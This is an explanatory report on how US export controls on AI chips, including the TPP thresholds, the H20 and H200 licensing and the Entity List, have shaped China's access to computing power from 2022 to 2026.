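# How US export controls on AI chips affect China's supply of computing power and its state computing programmes

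## What AI compute is and what the American rules restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the rules repeatedly. They now also cover the equipment and memory that chipmakers need and, from November 2026, data centres abroad that rent out such chips to Chinese companies. The chips, equipment, memory and data centres all contribute to the supply of compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Whether the controls explain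 that gap, or the Chinese state's programmes to build and pool computing capacity, depends first on what they restrict.

### What an AI chip does

The arithmetic in an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A processor does this by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total, a step called a multiply–accumulate. Most of these steps do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small processing cores can carry out thousands at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to draw images for games, are therefore well suited to the work. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that came out in late 2022 and has become a standard point of comparison for AI chips, has up to 16,896 cores for 32-bit arithmetic alone.

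*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia turned the graphics chip into an AI chip. In 2017 the company added Tensor Cores, units that process whole small matrices at once. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one cycle of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply–accumulates. Nvidia also designed its chips to work with shorter numbers. A 16-bit number (one stored as 16 binary digits) takes half the memory of a 32-bit number and needs less circuitry, and AI models tolerate the loss of precision well. The H100 can work with 8-bit numbers, and later chips can work with 4-bit numbers.

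Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by running huge amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A large training job needs far more speed and memory than any single chip has. One American rule singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running nonstop at its peak 8-bit speed would need about 1,600 years to perform that many. Ten thousand H100s would need about two months, and longer in practice because chips run well below peak speed in real training. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 25 chips, before counting the intermediate results that training has to keep.

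### Speed, memory and links

A chip's usefulness for this work depends on how fast it can read from memory as well as how fast it calculates. The parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and the chip has to fetch them before it can use them. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, according to NVIDIA's specifications. To keep its cores busy at peak speed, it must perform about 590 operations on every byte it fetches. If a task requires fewer operations per byte, the cores sit idle some of the time, and faster cores would not speed up the task.

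Inference is often limited by how fast the chip can read its memory. To produce each word or fragment of an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters again, and it does little arithmetic with each one. An H100 can read its entire memory about 42 times a second, so a model that fills the memory can produce at most about 42 fragments a second for one user, however fast the arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by answering many requests in the same pass. Training uses each parameter on many examples at once, so it depends more on processing speed.

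Training also depends heavily on the links between chips. Each chip works on a share of the data or of the model, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results before continuing. Nvidia's connection, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes a second in and out of an H100, about a quarter of the speed of the H100's memory. The standard alternative, PCIe, moves 128 gigabytes a second. When the links are slow, thousands of expensive processors sit idle part of the time, waiting for data.

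These capacities also improve at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting memory and links, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit processing speed had grown 2.6-fold. A rule based on only one of these quantities will therefore misjudge some chips, and some of the changes to the controls have been changes in which quantity BIS uses.

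### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure in the American rules is total processing performance (TPP). Its definition is short:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply–accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' published speeds already count them that way, so in practice the calculation is the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length puts different formats on one scale. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest result counts.

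The published figure for the H100 is 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) notes that such figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity is a shortcut: where at least two in every group of four numbers are zero, the chip can skip part of the work. TPP leaves the shortcut out. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed, so calculating with the 16-bit speed gives the same result. BIS set the threshold at 4,800 in 2022 and has kept it there. The H100's figure is 3.3 times the threshold.

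Researchers add up different kinds of AI chips using a related unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the conversion on peak 8-bit speed. For example, when Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI counted them as two million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. The world's cumulative total had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents when the explorer first appeared. Like TPP, the unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two stocks with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can do.

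### The A800, the H800 and the 2023 revision

BIS at first took links between chips into account. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the briefing at which BIS's head of export administration explained the rule, expressed the TPP threshold as 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits (300 × 16 = 4,800). Combining the two conditions made technical sense because chips that exchange data slowly are less suited to large training clusters. It also meant that a company could avoid the licence requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold.

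The rule covered Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100, so for China the company brought out the H800 and the A800, modified versions in which it chose to slow the links between chips. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the change as a cut in NVLink speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Those figures fit the A800, but the H100 started at 900, so the H800, at 400, lost more than half its link speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that the H800 also had weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. They describe the chips as otherwise basically identical to the banned ones, and the H800 had the same TPP as the H100.

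Epoch AI estimates that chips designed for the Chinese market made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal, from late 2022 to October 2023 and, with a later design, from about February 2024 to April 2025. Programmers could partly compensate for these chips' slower links. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and did this by changing how it divided work among them.

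BIS came to the view that the modified chips were too good. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it published that October and which took effect on 17 November, it wrote that certain chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link condition and set up two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Consequence for sales to China |
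|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. BIS added it to stop buyers from replacing one banned chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the H100 design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, and four of them together would match the original speed. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as before. A chip with that TPP would need a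 die of more than 668 square millimetres to get out of the upper tier, and more than 2,470 to get out of the lower tier as well, which is larger than any die a chip factory can print in one piece. Sellers can still stay under the limits, but only with chips that are slow for their size. BIS left out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which exempts most gaming hardware.

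Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of the B300, the fastest chip in their data, with the best chip Nvidia could export under each set of limits shows how much stricter this was. Under the 2022 conditions, the B300's TPP was 3.54 times that of the best exportable chip, because Nvidia could still export an H100-class processor if its links were slowed. Under the later thresholds, which their analysis takes from the rules as of 2025, the ratio was 23.6. These ratios compare single chips at peak speed and do not show how much compute Chinese buyers obtained in total. They also leave out memory, as the thresholds do. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a much slower processor and very fast memory.

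### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the H100. An ordinary export rule would not cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai, because it never crosses the American border. US law covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded this rule to cut off foreign supplies of chips to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) then created a version of the rule for advanced computing.

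That version has a product test and a destination test. A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it reaches the performance limits and is either the direct product of specified American software or technology, or made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. As BIS first wrote the destination test, a chip met it if the seller knew that the chip was going to China or into a computer bound for China. A chip that met both tests fell under American export regulations, and whoever shipped it needed a licence from BIS, wherever the shipment began. American technology is hard to avoid in this industry because, as Kendler noted in her briefing, some tools essential for high-end chip production come only from the United States.

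The same mechanism applies to Chinese designs. A company headquartered in China that uses American software to design a chip above the limits needs a licence to send the production technology to a foundry abroad. Without that provision, a Chinese firm could have designed its own replacement for the H100 and had TSMC make it.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to more countries, because it had found evidence of chips reaching China through third countries. It also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices are. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement for these companies had applied since November 2023. The advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule now applies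 worldwide.

### The Entity List

The United States restricts particular buyers as well as types of chip. The Entity List names organisations that the US government judges to be involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Sellers need a licence to supply these organisations even with many items that other Chinese customers can buy without one. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

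In October 2022 BIS applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, so that they could no longer obtain foreign-made substitutes. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centres, the server maker Sugon, AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, and the National University of Defense Technology. The university had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which BIS believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

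When restrictions apply only to named companies, businesses can reorganise to avoid them. The Congressional Research Service recounts that Huawei, a listed company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American firms. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

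### The stated purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies these controls on military grounds. The 2022 rule describes Chinese use of advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic jamming, and do calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cites surveillance that disregards human rights. In 2023, BIS put more weight on large AI models themselves and listed uses from automatic target recognition to cyber attacks.

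Most buyers of AI chips in China are civilian, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts the chips for nearly everyone in the country because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to remove the barriers between commercial research and the defence sector. According to BIS, the policy makes it harder for sellers to tell which items will end up in military programmes, so rules that depend on the seller knowing the final use lose their effect. Licences are still possible, and BIS expected the new chip controls to lead to about 1,600 more applications a year, but it presumes it will refuse applications for most Chinese buyers. It reviews applications case by case for plants in China that belong to American or allied companies.

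The controls had a broader aim from the start. Kendler cited Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who had argued that in advanced chips the country should no longer settle for a relative advantage but keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the goal as both denying military uses and slowing the growth of competitive Chinese capabilities. The same evidence can be judged differently depending on the aim, since a chip shortage at a commercial laboratory in Hangzhou would be a side effect of a purely military control but an intended result of a policy to maximise the US lead.

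### The rules by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious of the later measures, but it never operated as the bureau had planned. Issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it set out a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 partners could trade chips without a licence. Most other countries would receive them through approved data centres and within caps on total computing power. China, Russia and others in the bottom tier faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced unpublished American models, and is the source of the 10²⁶ operations figure. It was partly intended to stop Chinese companies from accessing restricted chips through third countries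 and cloud services.

Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text legally remained in the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, and that companies had been unsure in the meantime which parts still applied. Many accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's timeline, treat the May 2025 announcement as the rescission.

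Two other measures in the table, both from the Bureau of Industry and Security, changed what China can buy. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to get export licences for Nvidia's H200.

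| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Same controls for Macau |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density replace the link condition; licence also for Chinese companies' units abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List |
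| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing in three tiers |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| September 2025 | Entity List restrictions for affiliates, which BIS suspends in November |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies; formal rescission of most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

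### Five routes to compute

Under these rules a Chinese organisation has five ways to obtain computing power. It can import chips that fall below the limits or that BIS licenses for export. It can buy from domestic producers such as Huawei, whose output depends on equipment and memory that the United States also restricts. It can buy restricted chips from smugglers. It can rent remote access to chips in data centres abroad, which the controls long left largely unrestricted. And it can get more work out of the chips already in the country by improving software or pooling idle capacity.

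## The H20, a chip designed to fit the rules, and the evidence that it ran short

Legal imports are the best documented of these routes, and from early 2024 to April 2025 they consisted largely of one product, the H20. Nvidia designed it primarily for the Chinese market (Nvidia, 2025) and announced it in November 2023, after the revised rules had ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800. The H20 is useful for testing claims about scarcity because Nvidia's accounts record what the company sold and what it could not deliver, and Chinese distributors described what their customers could not get. The American and Chinese governments each blocked the chip at different times, so shortages in March, May and September 2025 had different causes.

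### Slow arithmetic, fast memory

The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as an H100 with fewer cores, optimised for inference and memory bandwidth. The two chips compare as follows:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | about 19 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
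| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes a second | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| NVLink speed | 900 gigabytes a second | 900 gigabytes a second |

The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 at which sellers had to notify BIS. It also stays under the density limit of 3.2 for slower chips. Its die is as large as the H100's, at about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9. A chip with the same TPP would have required notice if its die were smaller than 740 square millimetres. The density rule therefore made the H20 wasteful to produce, since it uses as much silicon as an H100 for 15% of the processing speed, but did not stop Nvidia from selling it.

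With the link condition gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the full NVLink speed that the H800 had lacked. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate product, but Chinese companies could still get it inside an H20.

### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, which fills 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. The minimum time to read it from memory, once for each fragment of an answer, is:

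- on an H20, 70 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds;
- on an H100, 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds.

A single user can therefore receive at most about 57 fragments a second from the H20 and 48 from the H100. The H20 is faster for this task because the arithmetic for one user takes less than a millisecond on either chip.

Before it answers, however, the model has to process the user's question and any attached documents, which it can do for all the text at once. This takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text, or 1.4 quadrillion operations for 10,000 fragments. At peak speed, an H100 performs them in 0.7 seconds and an H20 in 4.7 seconds, so the H20 is nearly seven times slower when arithmetic is the limit.

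Most commercial services fall between these extremes because they answer many users in one pass. Each user adds about 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic on an H20 and 0.07 on an H100, so beyond about 37 users the H20 spends longer calculating than reading from memory. With 100 users, a pass takes about 47 milliseconds on the H20 but still only 21 on the H100. These figures leave out the intermediate results that the model stores for each conversation, which the chip must also read. These results grow with the length of the text and make memory speed more important again. Blablová and Rahman (2025) also note, in the Epoch AI analysis *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that memory bandwidth matters especially for long inputs and outputs. The H20 therefore works best for models that write long outputs for a moderate number of users at a time.

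Training is usually limited by arithmetic speed, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to replace one H100, along with the extra servers and cabling. ByteDance and Tencent, two of the largest buyers, still planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and run inference on Huawei chips, according to Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia's main attraction was its programming system, CUDA, which developers have refined for more than fifteen years. They often described Huawei's equivalent as unstable and poorly documented.

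This also helps explain why companies bought the H20 when a Chinese chip looked better by the American measure. Huawei's Ascend 910B processes faster, at 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second against the H20's 148 trillion, but it reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes a second.

### Sales in 2024 and the rush after DeepSeek

Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, or around $12,000 each, according to *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*, a March 2025 Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about one million Nvidia chips of all types reached China legally that year, so the H20 must have made up most of the total, although neither number comes from Nvidia's accounts. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in processing speed, the measure used for H100-equivalents,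 but about 1.2 million in memory bandwidth.

Demand for the H20 jumped in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download R1 and run it on their own servers, and many Chinese companies did. They needed chips for inference with long outputs, the work the H20 is best suited to. Reuters reported in February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had significantly increased their H20 orders.

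Buyers had a second reason to order quickly, because Reuters had also reported in January that American officials were considering restrictions on the H20. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes time to develop controls, which may signal to companies that a restriction is coming and let Chinese buyers stockpile. It adds that China's antitrust authorities may have made stockpiling easier in 2020, when they approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on the condition that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

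Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in just over ten weeks, between the start of its quarter on 27 January 2025 and the American government's intervention on 9 April. In an average quarter of 2024 it had sold about $3 billion worth. The reports of a shortage therefore came when Nvidia was shipping more of these chips than before.

### The H3C notice

H3C, one of China's largest server makers and a major partner of Nvidia there, told its clients in a notice on 25 March 2025 that its stock of H20s was nearly gone and that the chip's international supply chain faced "significant uncertainties" because of geopolitical tension. It expected new shipments by mid-April, but warned of changes in raw-material policy, shipping disruptions and production problems after 20 April. H3C said it would allocate incoming chips on a "profit-first" principle, giving priority to stable, long-term customers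 whose orders had higher margins.

A server maker has a commercial interest in telling customers that stock is low, since worried customers order sooner and pay more. The allocation rule is harder to dismiss, because a seller can rank its customers by profit only if it has more orders than chips. An anonymous distributor of H20 servers gave Reuters a similar account. Suppliers had promised his company chips, but when it tried to buy them, the suppliers said they had already sold the chips at higher prices. His account is direct evidence that demand exceeded supply at the earlier price, although it is a single case and he gave no quantities.

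Other coverage partly repeats the same evidence. Yang and Wu, in *Nvidia H20 chips face Chinese supply shortage amid export concerns*, reported severe supply constraints among Chinese distributors, but they also cited the H3C notice. TrendForce's *China's Major Server Maker Reportedly Warns of NVIDIA's H20 Shortage* (2025) repeats the Reuters report. It also mentions new Chinese energy-efficiency rules as a possible concern for Nvidia. These rules were an early sign of pressure from the Chinese side, but they had not visibly reduced orders.

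In late March 2025, Chinese companies probably wanted more H20s than they could get. Sales figures don't show how many they meant to use immediately and how many they were stockpiling in case of a ban, since both motives lead to the same orders. Neither government was blocking the H20 at the time, but American policy contributed to the shortage indirectly, because BIS had banned the stronger alternatives and talk of further restrictions encouraged early buying. The immediate limit was production. Nvidia has at times faced lead times of more than twelve months, so it would have had to plan many of the H20s that arrived in March before R1 came out.

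### The American licence requirement of April 2025

The shipments expected in mid-April now needed a licence. The American government told Nvidia on 9 April that it would require one for exports of the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, another Reuters report, carried by Fidelity. The government cited the risk that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Reuters also quoted a group that thought the computer DeepSeek had used to train its earlier V3 model probably already breached the restrictions on supercomputers.

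Officials imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly. Nvidia later said that it covers the H20 and any other circuit that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Processing speed, which Nvidia had carefully cut, is not among the criteria. Removing more cores would therefore not have helped, and slowing the memory would have removed the chip's main strength. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May that the company could not reduce the H20 any further to comply.

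Because of the requirement, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchases it had already committed to, $1 billion less than it had first estimated. The requirement also stopped it from shipping $2.5 billion worth of H20s in the less than three weeks left in the quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. At the 2024 price, these lost sales correspond to roughly 200,000 and 670,000 chips.

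These are the largest numbers in the evidence for a shortage, but Nvidia opposed the restriction and had an interest in showing how much it cost. The $8 billion is a forecast, and it presumably includes orders from companies that were stockpiling. However, Nvidia gave it to investors as part of its revenue outlook, and the charge shows that the chips, or at least the contracts to make them, existed. The gap from 9 April therefore arose because the American government stopped Nvidia from selling H20s that it had to deliver and that Chinese customers wanted.

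The blocked chips had few other uses. Richard Windsor, an industry analyst whom Mobile World Live cited in April, thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell them in other markets because he estimated their processing speed at only about 14% of the H100's. Huang called the stock impossible to sell or repurpose. But in the next quarter Nvidia sold some H20s outside China, for a benefit of $180 million according to Fortune (2025). It recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter.

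### The July reversal and the 15% arrangement

Huang lobbied President Trump in person. According to Blablová and Rahman, he warned of a $5.5 billion loss and argued that the United States needed to keep exporting chips to maintain its lead in AI. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences for the H20, and the first ones followed in August.

The decision divided opinion in Washington. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of looser controls argued that sales would help American companies compete and might keep Chinese customers dependent on them. Opponents replied that advanced American chips would fill a gap that Chinese manufacturers could not yet fill. Much of the disagreement is about how soon Chinese companies could replace Nvidia. Selling them H20s might slow that process if it were going to happen within a few years anyway, but if they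 were going to remain short of good chips for much longer, each H20 would give them capacity they could not otherwise have had. The H20's memory strengthens the opponents' argument somewhat, because memory was one of the things Chinese chipmakers found hardest to obtain.

The government attached an unusual condition, that it would receive 15% of the proceeds from sales in China of the H20 and the MI308, a comparable chip made by Nvidia's American rival AMD. The Congressional Research Service said two legal prohibitions could be relevant, depending on how the arrangement worked. The US Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports, and a statute prohibits BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing export licences. Some former officials objected that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, when it had previously rejected Chinese attempts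 to negotiate over export controls.

The government never put the arrangement into a published legal form. In late August 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not issued a regulation. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned in a filing that any such request could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no similar arrangement. In May 2026 Nvidia still knew of no regulation, though it now described the expectation as "15% or more".

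The 15% share turned out to be small. In August 2025 Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if geopolitical problems eased, which would have made the share $300 million to $750 million. Its total H20 revenue under the new licences was about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026. A 15% share of that is about $9 million.

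### Beijing's advice against buying

By the time the licences arrived, the Chinese government had begun to discourage companies from buying the H20. On 31 July 2025, reports appeared that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned Nvidia over the security of its chips. By 12 August, Bloomberg was reporting that the authorities were urging companies to avoid the chip.

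Chinese officials said they were concerned that the H20 might contain built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia traces this concern to bills in the US Congress that would require security features in exported chips. The features under discussion included ways to track a chip's location and to slow or disable it after unauthorised use. Nvidia said that its GPUs, including the H20, had no such vulnerabilities. The bills had not passed and would not have altered the H20s already in Nvidia's warehouses, though Chinese officials could reasonably worry about what a future American law might require.

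Beijing may have had other motives. The Congressional Research Service suggested that it might use the security complaint to press for disclosures about Nvidia's technology and for access to better chips, and noted reports that it also wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. That reading fits the preliminary finding China's antitrust authority published on 15 September, that Nvidia had discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers by offering degraded products to comply with American rules. Beijing was thus advising companies not to buy the H20 while accusing Nvidia of selling them nothing better, which would make sense if it wanted either stronger American chips or more business for Chinese chipmakers.

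According to press reports in late August, Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on the H20. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress put H20 sales for the quarter to late October at about $50 million. Large orders had "never materialized", she said, because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. For three successive quarters, Nvidia's figures allow a comparison between what it sold in China and what it believed it could have sold:

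| Quarter ending | H20 sales in China | Further sales Nvidia thought possible | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion | American licence requirement, from 9 April |
| July 2025 | None | About $8 billion | American licence requirement |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | $2 billion to $5 billion | Chinese advice against buying |

Because Kress mentioned competition, it is unclear how much of the last gap Beijing caused. Chinese chips were improving, and companies that had stocked up before April could wait. But it is hard to believe that customers who had bought $4.6 billion worth of H20s in ten weeks lost almost all interest within half a year for commercial reasons alone. In July Blablová and Rahman still found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek relied mainly on Nvidia chips, while Huawei was reportedly aiming for only 400,000 of its Ascend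 910 chips in all of 2025. In August 2026 Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, and it no longer mentioned competition as the reason.

Before August 2025, Chinese companies that could not get H20s were held back by limited production or an American ban. After that, the chips were in stock and the United States had licensed sales to some customers, so the few deliveries that autumn are poor evidence that American controls were leaving China short of computing power. They do suggest that Beijing was willing to give up some computing power in the short term.

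### The H20 in 2026

The licences did not revive the trade. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia wrote that it had been unable to sell its H20 inventory. It had in fact sold $60 million worth the previous year, but at the 2024 price that is only about 5,000 chips, compared with a million in 2024. Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-centre market because it had no competitive product that both governments would approve for wide distribution.

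AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping any licensed Hopper-generation chips to China, but gave no reason. Hopper includes the H20 and the much faster H200, which the United States had started licensing that February. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the preceding quarter, but the AsiaOne report links these sales to the H200, and nothing in it suggests that H20 sales had recovered.

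Nvidia's accounts show that legal H20 sales had all but ended by 9 April 2025, but some commentary still counts the chip as part of China's current supply. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, who said that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and the H200 altogether. For the H20, that gap had already opened in the spring of 2025. Wang put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market that year at 55%. Much of that share must come from H20s that Chinese companies bought in the first few months, unless the estimate also counts other Nvidia products or chips that arrived by other routes.

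## The H200 and the limits set by both governments

On 8 December 2025, while Nvidia's H20s remained unsold, President Trump announced that American companies could sell Nvidia's much more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. According to JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's MI325X. The H200, released in 2024, is an H100 with larger and faster memory. It calculates at the same speed, with a TPP of about 15,800, but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it at 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. It is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic and a fifth faster at reading memory, so it suits both training and inference.

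Almost a year later, Chinese companies had received only a small fraction of the H200s that US rules allowed. Each sale needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments, which had different aims.

### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review some applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have:

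- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

These ceilings lie just above the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. They exclude Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, which has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second. Unlike the thresholds of 2022 and 2023, the new ceilings also limit memory bandwidth. BIS restricted the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit just under the ceilings would not qualify.

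The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If Nvidia applied to ship H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, BIS would still presume denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to travel to the United States first.

### The conditions for a licence

An applicant must first show that its exports stay within a volume cap. For each chip model, the total processing performance exported to China and Macau may be at most half of the total that American customers have bought for use in the United States since the model went on sale. American purchases of Blackwell chips therefore do not raise the cap for the H200.

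The applicant must also certify that there is enough supply in the United States. The exports must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, and producing the exported chips must not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

The export conditions also bar military users and organisations on the Entity List from receiving the chips or using them remotely. The applicant must submit the Chinese buyer's procedures for screening its own customers and a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of models trained on them to users the applicant has not disclosed.

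Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than stated in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale.

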